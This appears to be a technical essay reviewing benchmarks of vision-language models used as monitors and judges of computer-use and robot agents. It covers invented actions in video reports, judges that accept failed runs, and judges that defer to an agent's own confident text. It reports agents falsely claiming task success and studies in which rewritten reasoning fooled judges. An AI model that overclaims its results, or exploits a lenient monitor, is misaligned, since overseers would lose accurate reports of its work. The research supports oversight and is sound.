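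A yes-or-no question names the ending, which may itself prompt a model to say it happened. The researchers therefore also asked the models to describe what the person did. Depending on the model, between 5.7% and 66.8% of the descriptions included the missing ending, with Qwen3-VL-8B at 57.0%. Tarsier2-7B had the lowest rate, but it said yes to about 52% of the missing endings when asked about them directly. So asking a monitor "Did the robot put the cup on the shelf?" may produce a false report that asking "What did the robot do?" would not.

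Qwen3-VL-8B was worst at rejecting ordinary actions that hadn't happened. Among false actions that were common with their object, it rejected 67.3% of those with the highest PMI, but only 21.9% in the middle band and 30.3% in the lowest. The researchers suggest that an action closely tied to one object needs stronger visual confirmation, while "pick up" and "put down" go with almost any object. This matters for monitoring because much of what a robot arm does is pick things up and put them down.

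More frames also made the model more likely to answer yes when asked whether the video showed an action. On the object questions, going from 2 frames to 128 raised its accuracy on real actions from 29.0% to 66.7%, but lowered its accuracy on absent actions from 73.5% to 50.6%. Sampling more frames reduces missed actions, but it doesn't seem to prevent invented ones.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a monitor invents actions in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for the false actions most likely to fool the models. They also tested only human movement and didn't include any leading closed models. I expect models watching robots would also tend to report the usual ending, but *MoHallBench* doesn't test this.

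### Remembering a moment that was cut

People fill in missing moments too. In a 2011 experiment by the psychologists Brent Strickland and Frank Keil, people watched videos in which someone was about to kick or throw something, with the moment of contact removed. They often reported seeing the contact when the rest of the video implied it, and less often when it didn't.

Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on video models in *Not Another Text Benchmark*. They chose 20 home videos with a clear moment of contact or release, such as a shoe leaving a foot, and made six versions of each, three with the moment and three without. In each set of three, one version continues with what really followed, one continues with unrelated footage, and one has its segments shuffled. The model sees one version and then the contact frame, and has to say whether that frame appeared in the video.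 Each model saw 30 clips with the frame and 30 without.

| Model | Said yes when the frame was there | Said yes when the frame was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 37% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears less reliable than Qwen mostly because it answers yes more often. The two models are equally able to tell the cases apart, each with a d′ of 0.51. This standard measure of discrimination is the difference between the z-scores of the two yes rates, and zero means no ability to tell the cases apart. Neither model was good at the task. Qwen's overall accuracy of 60% was the best of ten models, while ten people tested on a subset scored 80%.

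There is only weak evidence that the models, like people, report seeing the contact because the later footage implies it. Gemini showed the pattern only in part, and Qwen said yes to missing frames less often when the footage implied contact than when it didn't. With so few clips, Chakraborty and colleagues don't claim that the differences between versions are statistically significant. The test is good evidence that these two models will confirm a moment they were never shown, but a general tendency to say yes could explain much of this. Both models are also well behind current ones.

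### Inventions in ordinary descriptions

A person reading a monitor's log will usually see a description of the run, and errors add up across its sentences. *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had five models describe 500 videos, from four seconds to 90 minutes long, and had people check every sentence. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but on average 24.1% of the sentences in each of its descriptions were wrong, and 91.1% of its descriptions had at least one wrong sentence.

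Some of these errors are about an object, a location or the order of events rather than an invented action, though errors about actions were among the most common. The second figure also depends on the length of the descriptions. Gemini's had about 19 checked sentences each. Even if only one sentence in twenty were wrong, independently of the others, 62% of descriptions that long would contain an error.

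Asking the model to check the description afterwards catches only some of the errors. Given the video without sound, Gemini 3 Flash caught 37% of the wrong sentences in an average description. Its combined score for catching errors without flagging correct sentences fell by nearly half when it checked descriptions it had written itself.

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) reports a much better result for the same model. In 83.6% of cases, the model accepted a true statement about a video and also rejected a version with one detail changed. This task is easier because the model judges one short statement about a clip of around 50 seconds. The false statements were also written for the test, while those in *VidOmni-Bench* are mistakes that models actually made, so they were presumably plausible to a model in some sense.

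Another test suggests that filling in events can also hide real ones. In *NOAH* (2025), researchers inserted a clip of a different event into a video. When the clip resembled the rest of the video, the models invented more events and left out more real ones, and they often ignored the inserted clip entirely. This is a weakness in a monitor because unusual actions often look much like routine ones.

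Newer models are better, at least on short clips. In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of 15-second videos with nearly the same background but a different action, object or order of events. They asked yes-or-no questions about the videos and gave credit only when every answer in a set was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2%, GPT-5.4 62.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.8%, compared with 74.3% for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to people on the paper's measure of false positives (10.1% against 9.3%).

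None of these tests includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on *EvOrderBench* suggest that the best current models can leave a gap in their account, rather than invent an action to fill it, when prompted to. The results don't show that they do so in a long description.

### Seen, inferred or invented

The diver in the shortened clip almost certainly did enter the water, so "the diver entered the water" is a good guess about what happened. It is wrong only as a report of what the clip shows.

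People use monitors to find the cases where the usual thing didn't happen. A monitor that always reports the usual ending may be right most of the time, but it will miss all of those cases.

A monitor can't report only what the frames show directly. The survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues uses the report "the person is standing up" to separate two kinds of error. The report is a distortion if the video shows the person changing position but the model gets the change wrong, for instance by reversing it, and a fabrication if no change of position is visible. But if someone is sitting in one frame and standing in the next, it is reasonable to report that they stood up, even though no frame shows it.

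It makes sense to sort the actions in a report into three groups. An action is seen if the frames show it happening. It is inferred if it best explains what changed between the frames before and after it. It is invented if the frames give no real support for it, even if it would be normal in that situation.

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup on a table. The footage cuts out for 12 seconds, and when it resumes, the cup is on a shelf.

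| Sentence in the report | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot reached for the cup." | Seen | The frames before the cut show it. |
| "After the cut, the cup was on the shelf." | Seen | The frames after the cut show it. |
| "The cup moved from the table to the shelf during the cut." | Inferred | It follows from the two views, if this is the same cup. |
| "The robot put the cup on the shelf." | Inferred, less safely | The robot was reaching for it, but a person could have moved it. |
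| "The robot set the cup down gently." | Invented | No frame shows how the cup was handled. |
| "The robot rinsed the cup first." | Invented | Nothing in the footage suggests it. |

Whether a sentence counts as an invention depends on the footage as well as the wording. If the recording had ended with the reach, "the robot put the cup on the shelf" would be an invention, even if the robot then did exactly that. A model could easily produce that sentence from learned patterns of which actions usually follow others. *MoHallBench* counted action sequences and found that taking a cup, glass or bottle was followed by putting it somewhere 59% of the time and by drinking from it the other 41%.

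I think a monitor should mark an inference when another plausible course of events fits the same frames and would change what the reader does. Labelling every inference would make the report unreadable. If the gripper is touching the cup in one frame and holding it half a second later, "the robot grasped the cup" needs no qualification. Whether the robot or a person moved the cup doesn't matter to someone who only wants the table cleared, but it does if the verdict will be used to reward the robot in training. Similarly, an order confirmation that appears after a gap in a screen recording is good evidence that someone placed the order. But if the question is whether the agent bought something without permission, the monitor has to report that the recording doesn't show the click.

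A good report about the cup could be this short: "The robot reaches for the cup at 0:14. There is no footage until 0:26, when the cup is on the shelf. The robot probably moved it, but no frame shows this."

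## How accurate are its verdicts on recordings of computer use?

Most tests of monitors on computer use score only the verdict, because it is a single answer, while a description has to be checked sentence by sentence. In *OSReward*, the broadest of these tests, Sun and colleagues had 27 models judge the same 1,019 runs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the right verdict on 89.7% of all the runs and 69.7% of a subset of 284 hard ones.

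The newest judges in the test date from spring 2026, before the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 81.0% with GPT-4o to 87.4% with GPT-5, fell to 83.9% with GPT-5.2, then rose to 89.5% with GPT-5.5. The models available in December 2026 may well do better.

### How the runs got their labels

Sun and colleagues recorded new runs because the labels in existing collections often come from imperfect checking scripts, and some of the tasks are too ambiguous to have a correct verdict. People wrote instructions for tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models tried to carry them out in up to 100 steps. The desktops and phones held real files and decoys such as look-alikes, so an agent could fail in ordinary ways, like editing the wrong document. In the final set, 440 runs succeeded and 579 failed.

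Three people read each run in full and labelled it independently. They agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. When three people split over a yes-or-no verdict, at most two of them can be right. On average, then, an annotator's first verdict matched the final label on at most about 94% of the runs that were kept, so 89.7% isn't far below what one careful person could achieve.

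A run is labeled a failure if the task asks for a fact and the agent answers without looking it up, even if the answer is correct. Not every user of a monitor would want a rule this strict. The judges' prompt contained the same rule.

The judges saw only the last five screenshots, with a red circle around each click, but they had the agent's reasoning and actions from every step. The prompt included a warning that the agent might wrongly claim success in this text.

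### Most judges let failures through

The table gives results for seven of the 27 judges, first on all runs and then on the hard ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Hard: accuracy | Hard: success recall | Hard: failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
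| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 95.7% | 81.8% | 59.5% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

The judges differed far more in failure recall, the share of failed runs they caught, than in accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same accuracy over the full set, but Flash accepted 18% of failed runs and Pro accepted 14%. Qwen3-VL-30B, the lowest-scoring judge, accepted nearly every successful run and more than half of the failed ones.

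Sun and colleagues report that failed runs the judges accepted outnumbered successful runs they rejected by three to one. The recalls the paper lists for all 27 judges average out to 23% of failed runs accepted and 7% of successful runs rejected. In two-thirds of all errors, the agent stopped before reaching the goal and the judge accepted the run anyway. Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own text.

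The bias is much smaller in the best judges. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. A few models have the opposite bias. GPT-5.2, for example, rejected about 119 successful runs and accepted about 45 failed ones. According to the paper, accepted incomplete tasks make up at least 48% of every judge's mistakes. That can't be right for GPT-5.2, because by these figures accepted failures of all kinds make up only about 28% of its errors.

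Training can also change a judge's bias toward calling runs successes or failures. Sun and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 judged examples, then on about 3,000 runs that were mostly failures it had trouble rejecting. Its failure recall rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while its success recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. Accuracy still rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. At list prices, judging the whole test set costs about $1.36 with this model and $86 with Claude Opus 4.8.

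### The hard runs

The annotators had disagreed on most of the 284 hard runs, and the senior reviewers checked every hard run again. Of these runs, 70% are failures, many of which look like completed tasks and even end with the agent declaring success. The average judge was right on 52% of the hard runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 69.7%, but a judge that rejected every run would have matched it.

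These hard runs account for most of the difference between strong and weak judges. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 735 easier runs, on which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, were both right about 97% of the time. On the full set, the two were nine points apart.

A monitor's accuracy in practice will therefore depend heavily on how many of the agent's failures look like successes. Better agents probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their failures would be hard to spot. The same monitor could then become less accurate as agents improve.

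Among the hard runs, the judges did worst on Windows and best on Android. The paper doesn't test why. One possible reason is that phone tasks tend to take fewer steps. Another is that the Windows recordings come from 2K and 4K screens, where text can be very small.

The judges' accuracy also depended on why the agent failed. They had the most trouble when the agent had misread the screen, and the next most when it had the right plan but clicked or typed the wrong thing. Planning and reasoning errors were easier to catch, probably because the agent's text reveals them. In one run, the agent opened the right statistics page on Yahoo Finance but misread the figure it was looking for. In another, it entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero from nonzero data. A judge has to read the numbers on the screen to catch either mistake.

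Sun and colleagues also compared eight judges with the checking scripts of OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. In 88% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a run that the script rejected. Agreement fell from 76% to 57% once runs went past 16 steps. The scripts are sometimes wrong too, so the judge may have been right in some of these disagreements.

The paper attributes the drop to five screenshots being too few to confirm that a long task is complete. That is plausible, but in *OSReward* itself, accuracy moved by two or three points with no clear trend when the researchers varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen. A judge that relies mostly on the agent's text may make little use of extra screenshots.

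### A judge that sees only the video

Song and colleagues' judge, ExeVRM, gets the user's instruction and a video with one screenshot per step, but none of the agent's text. If a run has more than 100 steps, the software picks 100 evenly spaced frames. A judge like this works with any agent, whatever its action format, and the agent can't sway it by falsely claiming success in its written reasoning.

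The researchers built ExeVRM by training Qwen3-VL, an open model, on about 53,000 examples. Public recordings of computer use mostly show tasks done correctly, so the researchers created examples of failure by changing the instructions paired with successful recordings. They gave GPT-5.2 part of a successful recording and asked for a different instruction that would make sense on the same screens but that the recording doesn't fulfil. If the recording shows someone making a column bold, for example, the new instruction might be to make it italic. GPT-5.2 also had to explain the mismatch and name the first step where it becomes evident, so that ExeVRM could learn to locate errors as well as detect them.

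A recording paired with a mismatched instruction is a convenient but imperfect substitute for a real failure, because it shows someone competently doing a different task. An agent that really fails is usually attempting the right task and may get most of it done. The training data also include real failures, from about 23,000 attempts by 30 agents at 361 OSWorld tasks. 32% of those attempts succeeded.

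### How it fits sharp screenshots into memory

ExeVRM makes room for sharper frames by discarding redundant patches in two ways.

The first removes large uniform areas within a frame. The software links neighbouring patches into groups when their vectors (the vision encoder's lists of numbers) are nearly the same. It then discards every group of more than 40 patches, such as an empty desktop background. Icons and text differ from their surroundings, so they usually end up in small groups and are kept.

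The second removes repetition over time. For each position on the screen, the software stores a reference patch, starting with the one in the first frame. It compares each later patch at that position with the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is above 0.9999, it discards the new patch. Otherwise it keeps the patch and makes it the new reference.

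The software can catch slow changes because it compares each patch with the last one it kept, rather than with the previous frame. A similarity of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of about 0.81 degrees. Suppose a progress bar fills so slowly that a patch's vector turns by 0.3 degrees per frame. A comparison with the previous frame would discard every patch. The difference from the last kept patch, however, grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and then 0.9 degrees, at which point the software keeps the new patch and compares later ones with it.

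A patch reaches the language model only if it passes both tests, which could be a problem when the evidence is an empty space. If an agent clears a document, the blank page is new, so the comparison over time keeps it. But it is also a large uniform area, so the first test may discard it. Song and colleagues don't report this case, but they found that discarding uniform areas lowers accuracy. With the 4-billion-parameter version, removing only repeated patches gave 80.3% accuracy, and removing only uniform areas gave 77.6%. Doing both gave 80.1% and used much less memory than either alone.

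Higher resolution seems to have helped. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 81.5% with video 360 pixels high and 84.7% with video 720 pixels high.

### Where its advantage comes from

The test set has 789 recordings, about half of them successes. The monitor's score of 84.7% compares with 75.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.3% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro, the best of the general models tested. Its lead looks less general when the results are broken down by type of recording.

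| Recordings | ExeVRM 8B | GPT-5.2 | Seed-2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using Ubuntu | 82.5% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| People using Ubuntu | 84.0% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| People using Mac or Windows | 89.0% | 74.5% | 81.0% |
| Android | 83.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |

On the agents' own attempts at tasks, ExeVRM ties with GPT-5.2, and Seed-2.0 Pro beats both. ExeVRM's lead comes from the other three groups, which draw on the collections where the researchers created failures by changing the instruction. ExeVRM had trained on thousands of examples made the same way, and the general models presumably hadn't. The agents' own attempts, in the first row, are closer to what a monitor judges in practice, though they cover only ten tasks.

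ExeVRM's advantage over GPT-5.2 is mainly in recognizing success. Its success recall is 87.7%, against 66.5% for GPT-5.2, which was also strict in *OSReward*. On long runs, ExeVRM too can mistake a successful run for a failure because of trial and error along the way, such as an agent clicking several wrong cells in a spreadsheet before finding the right one.

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model from which the researchers built ExeVRM 8B, was lenient in one of the two tests and strict in the other. In *OSReward*, where it saw the agent's text and five screenshots, it accepted 99.8% of successes and caught 59.9% of failures. In Song and colleagues' test, where it saw only video and had no extra training, it accepted 49.9% of successes and, judging from its precision, caught about 86% of failures. The tasks and prompts also differed, so the missing text may not fully explain the change. Still, a model's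 leniency can vary between setups, so a team that changes what its monitor sees should measure its recall on both successes and failures again.

ExeVRM must also identify when the first error happened. Song and colleagues scored this on 200 recordings by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true time ranges by the total time the two ranges cover. If the error lasts from second 10 to second 14 and the model predicts seconds 12 to 18, the overlap is two seconds and the total is eight, for a score of 0.25. ExeVRM scored higher than every model they compared it with. A person checking the verdict can use the predicted range to go straight to the suspicious step instead of replaying the whole run.

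### Does seeing the whole run help?

Earlier judges received much less of a run. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 test by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues of judges for web agents, included a simple judge that receives only the last screenshot, plus the agent's actions and reasoning. It has to decide whether the agent succeeded and answer questions about side effects, unnecessary steps and loops.

Song and colleagues adapted this method to desktop recordings, using both the first and the last screenshot, and ran it with Qwen3-VL-8B. They conclude that full video works better than a few snapshots. But ExeVRM was trained for this task and the simple judge was not, so it is fairer to compare the simple judge with the same model given the full video before training.

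| Qwen3-VL-8B | People using Ubuntu | People using Mac or Windows |
|---|---|---|
| First and last screenshots plus the agent's text | 58.5% | 78.2% |
| Full video, no extra training | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Full video after training (ExeVRM) | 84.0% | 89.0% |

Full video without training was better than snapshots and text on Ubuntu but worse on Mac and Windows. Training helped by at least 15 points on both. There is therefore strong evidence for training a judge on such recordings, but only mixed evidence, at least for this small model, that it benefits from seeing the whole run.

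### What the mistakes look like

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) is smaller and older than *OSReward*, but it examines individual mistakes more closely. It tests seven open models as judges on 272 human-labeled desktop runs, all shorter than 25 steps. The best, GLM-4.5V, judged 82.0% of the runs correctly.

The researchers tried two prompts with each model. The first asked the model to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the agent had succeeded. With this prompt, GLM-4.5V accepted 92.8% of successes and caught 70.7% of failures. The second prompt also asked about redundant steps, the first error and what the agent should have done instead. With it, GLM-4.5V was stricter, accepting 77.0% of successes and catching 83.5% of failures, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, at 80.1%.

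The team then examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes under the stricter prompt and sorted them by cause:

- In 19 cases the model had the relevant facts but reasoned badly. It recognized that the agent had correctly set a comma as the decimal separator, for example, then talked itself out of the right verdict.
- In 16 cases it misread the screen. An agent had to strike through a line of text and missed the last few characters, and the model accepted the result.
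- In nine cases it misunderstood an action. An agent clicked "OK" in a dialog, but the model concluded that the agent had never confirmed.
- In eight cases it didn't know the software well enough. A user wanted larger text and the agent magnified the whole screen. The model accepted this because it didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for the two.

No judge could have settled the remaining case from the screenshots. The agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, and the file size never appeared on the screen.

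Judging a single step was harder than judging a whole run. The test includes 346 steps that the researchers chose because they were important and easy to misjudge, either good actions that weren't obvious or bad ones that looked reasonable. GLM-4.5V judged 67.9% of these correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A monitor that judges whole runs fairly well may still be poor at identifying which action caused a failure.

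### When a window hides the evidence

A judge can also go wrong because the state it needs to check is no longer in view. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WindowsWorld*, used Qwen3-VL-Plus to check both the final result of a task and intermediate goals such as "the file is open". They compared its verdicts with those of two people on 100 tasks containing 518 of these goals.

They describe two kinds of error. Sometimes the judge accepted a goal that the agent hadn't reached, because the history suggested that an action had worked and another window covered the place where the result should have been. In other cases the agent briefly reached the goal, then minimized or switched the window, and the judge missed the success because the screenshot no longer showed it. A monitor could avoid some of these errors by answering "not visible", if its instructions allow that, or by having the agent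 bring the window back before finishing.

Overall, the judge agreed well with people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 on the intermediate goals and 0.83 on the final results. That is surprisingly good for a Qwen3-VL model, given how many failures models of that family accepted in *OSReward*. One possible reason is that a narrow question about a visible state is easier to answer than whether a whole task succeeded. Another is that many of the failures in *WindowsWorld* may have been obvious, since even the best agent completed only about 20% of the tasks.

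### From a verdict to a list of actions

A monitor can give the right verdict without knowing what the agent did. An order confirmation on the last screen may be enough to show that the agent bought the product, but only a list of the actions would show whether the agent also changed the delivery address and then changed it back.

*Sharingan* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested whether VLMs could list a user's actions from a desktop recording. Each entry had to give the type of operation (click, select, scroll, drag or type), what the user acted on, and the application. The model had to infer clicks from visual cues, such as the pointer turning into a hand, a button changing colour, or a menu opening. It listed the actions in overlapping parts of the video, corrected each list in a second pass, and merged the lists.

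The researchers used 40 recordings of up to ten seconds, mostly with one or two actions, and 41 more realistic recordings from YouTube, with an average of 7.7 actions. The models of the time identified the type of operation with 70% to 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, a model with 75% accuracy would correctly identify all the types in a sequence of eight actions only about one time in ten.

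Even these figures overstate how accurately the list describes what happened. A model can recognize a click and still name the wrong button. The scoring also ignores order. It matches each real action with any unused entry in the model's list that fits, so a list of correct actions in reverse order gets full marks. In the earlier example of the spreadsheet and its backup, "saved, then deleted" and "deleted, then saved" would score the same.

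As a more practical check, Chen and colleagues fed the extracted actions to software that tried to repeat them. It reached the right result for six of nine recordings. These recordings showed mostly simple clicks and typing, because the software couldn't handle other actions.

They also tried to help the model by detecting the regions of the screen that had changed and having it describe each change. The descriptions included many changes unrelated to the user's actions; a page can, for example, load an advertisement or update a clock by itself. Results sometimes got worse.

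*The Invisible Mentor* (2025) uses a newer model, GPT-4.1, to list what people do in spreadsheets so that it can recommend better ways of working. The model receives the recording in batches, together with the actions it has already found, and adds any new ones. Its prompt tells it to predict actions that no frame shows by comparing the frames before and after. If a cell's contents have changed, it must "speculate the possible actions" behind the change.

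A plausible guess is often good enough for a tool that recommends shortcuts, but a monitor would have to mark such a guess as an inference. This is because an agent might calculate a total with a formula or type in the number, and the cell would look the same.

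## Does it report the screen or the agent's own account?

An action log would show whether the agent used a formula or typed the number. Many monitors receive such a log with the screenshots, and often the agent's written reasoning and closing message too. The log records the commands the agent issued, though a command can fail. The reasoning and closing message are the agent's own account, which may be mistaken. A monitor that relies on this account can pass a failed run because the agent wrote that it had succeeded.

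### What changes a verdict

The judges in *OSReward* normally receive five screenshots and the agent's full text. Sun and colleagues reran twelve of them with parts of that input removed or changed.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all of the agent's text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show different screenshots (the last three, or the first and the last two) | Under half a point | 5–7% |
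| Change nothing and rerun some judges with random sampling | Almost none | 6–9% |

The last row shows how often verdicts flip when the same judge is asked again. Choosing different screenshots flips no more verdicts than that. The comparison is a little unfair because the judges in the other rows always gave their most probable answer, which leaves less to chance. Removing all the text still has a far larger effect than asking again.

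Sun and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the text and that the visual details barely matter. The evidence for the text's influence is good, but the claim about visual details is less certain because every one of these changes left the final screenshot in place. A judge could rely heavily on that screenshot and be little affected by changes to the others. Removing all the screenshots would be a fairer comparison with removing all the text.

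We can also use the two numbers in each row to work out how often the text helped the judges and how often it hurt. A flipped yes-or-no verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Removing the text flipped 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so about 15% of verdicts became wrong and about 8% became right. When only the reasoning was removed, 6.7% became wrong and 4.9% became right. Some of these flips are noise, but the reasoning seems to have misled the judges almost as often as it helped them.

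### When the agent declares success

Relying on the agent's account would make a judge lenient, because agents overstate their success more often than they understate it. *CURA* (2026) compares two computer-use agents on 361 tasks. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, claimed completion 331 times and was right 80.7% of the time. It failed 71 tasks, claimed to have completed 64 of those, and never declared failure. A judge that believed every claim would catch only seven of the 71 failures. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was right in only 44.9% of its claims, but it admitted failure 142 times.

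Coding agents show the same tendency. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done." According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores false completion claims in its Claude 5 system cards, and OpenAI lists overclaiming success among misaligned behaviours in its GPT-5.6 card.

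An agent can make a false claim without intending to deceive. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers interfered with websites while agents used them. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A monitor that relies on the agent's account repeats the agent's mistakes, including honest ones.

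One *OSReward* case fits Sun and colleagues' view that relying on text makes judges lenient. The task required the agent to run "git status", and the terminal shows neither the command nor any output, but the agent's narration outweighed that evidence. However, Sun and colleagues' input tests report only accuracy and flips, so they don't show whether judges became stricter without the text.

Experiments that change only the agent's account give more direct evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that altering a web agent's reasoning, while keeping the same screenshots and actions, led judges to accept many failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a small test with customer-service agents that work entirely in text. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20–25% of the judges' verdicts changed.

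Reliance on text can't fully explain the errors, because judges with the same input err in opposite directions. Judges also differ in how much proof they require before accepting a run as successful. In *OSReward*, GPT-5.2 was too strict even though it read the same accounts as the other judges. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on phone recordings. They ran five judging methods with two different models and collected the runs that at least four of the methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such runs were successes judged as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures judged as successes.

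### Does removing the text help?

Removing an agent's false claim doesn't tell the judge what happened. Advani tested five judges on how well they separated runs that falsely claimed success from runs that succeeded. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 with the full record, 0.640 without the closing message, and 0.605 without any of the agent's language. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with either removal. These judges are old models and saw no screenshots, so the test shows only that hiding the agent's account isn't enough by itself.

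Text also carries evidence that a few late screenshots lack. In *OSReward*, removing the text hurt performance several times more on web tasks than on average, because words the agent typed earlier may not appear on the last screens. If the text mainly makes up for missing screenshots, more screenshots should be able to replace some of it.

Wang and colleagues' results support this. They had people label 931 agent runs on phones and gave a simple judge different inputs, always including the agent's actions.

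| Added to the action log | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 3 screenshots | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 3 screenshots and the agent's reasoning | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 16 screenshots at a quarter of the resolution | 86.5% | 91.2% |

The reasoning added 1.7 points for one model and nothing for the other. Both did better with more screenshots and no reasoning, even though the pictures were less sharp. But with 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth of the resolution, accuracy fell to 82.3% and 86.6%.

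Extra screenshots made no consistent difference in *OSReward*, perhaps because Sun and colleagues took them from the end of the run, while Wang and colleagues spread them over the whole run.

### When a claim contradicts the frames

A monitor may read the footage correctly when asked a neutral question and still agree with a confident claim that contradicts it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Caved or Convinced* with questions about the order of two actions. They inserted two short action clips into a background video, then made a second version with the clips swapped, so a user's claim about which action came first was true of one version and false of the other. They also shifted the sampling so that the 16 frames included either both actions or neither.

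Four of the nine open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could barely read the order even without a claim. The table shows the other five. The first column is derived from the paper's no-claim scores. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Right order, no claim | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a false claim | Accepts either claim when the frames miss both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 83% | 99% | 87% | 96% |
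| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78% | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76% | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 77% | 26% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73% | 95% | 82% | 92% |

Molmo2 was the best at reading the order, yet it accepted 87% of false claims. If half of all claims are true, its accuracy when given a claim is the average of 99% on true claims and 13% on false ones, or 56%. That is 27 points lower than without a claim, although the frames showed the answer. InternVL3 is the exception, since by the same calculation its accuracy with a claim was about 76%, the same as without one.

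A model that gets better at reading the order of events doesn't necessarily become harder to sway. When Cao and colleagues told Molmo2 the time of each frame, its accuracy when given no claim rose to about 87%, but the gap between how often it accepted true claims and how often it accepted false ones stayed at 12 points.

The cases in the last column need a different remedy. If the frames miss both actions, the two versions of the video look identical to the model, so it will accept true and false claims equally often. Training it to trust the user less would make it reject true and false claims more often, by the same amount. Only better frames, or letting the model answer "unclear", can help. A monitor that receives an agent's account and a sparse sample of frames has the same problem when the deciding moment falls between two frames.

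The tests used small models, artificial videos and blunt claims from a user. A monitor whose prompt warns about false accounts may resist them better. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether a user's claim would sway the closed models that did well on *EvOrderBench*.

### Written testimony against observation

Stronger models show some of the same weakness when all the evidence is text. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models about simulated worlds, some of which contained signposts or notice boards. If a sign conflicted with direct observation, the observation counted as the truth. Even strong models partly deferred to a signpost that contradicted what they could observe, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models consistently favour written testimony.

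In Liu and colleagues' most striking result, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers in one level 42.0% of the time with a notice board present and 28.4% without it. This is harder to interpret because the board was accurate, so believing it shouldn't have caused errors. They suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning whether or not the rules are correct.

A chess test measures the harm from a false record more clearly. The models saw a diagram of the board. In one condition, they also saw a line of standard notation for the same position, but with two pieces swapped. The false line raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%, so the best models mostly relied on the diagram. Several weaker models did no worse or improved. Because the diagram was made of text characters, the test doesn't show how a model weighs a picture against words.

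### Show the text, withhold it, or read the pictures first

The case for showing the monitor the agent's text is strongest when the monitor gets only a few screenshots. The text can show what the agent typed, what plan it followed and what it did in steps without a screenshot. It may also include an admission of failure, which is usually worth believing. The judges in *OSReward* were more accurate with the text, and Sun and colleagues recommend keeping all of it when labelling runs for training.

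That advice is risky if the labels are used as rewards, because training could teach the agent to write confident closing messages. A monitor that judges only the video, like ExeVRM, can't reward those messages.

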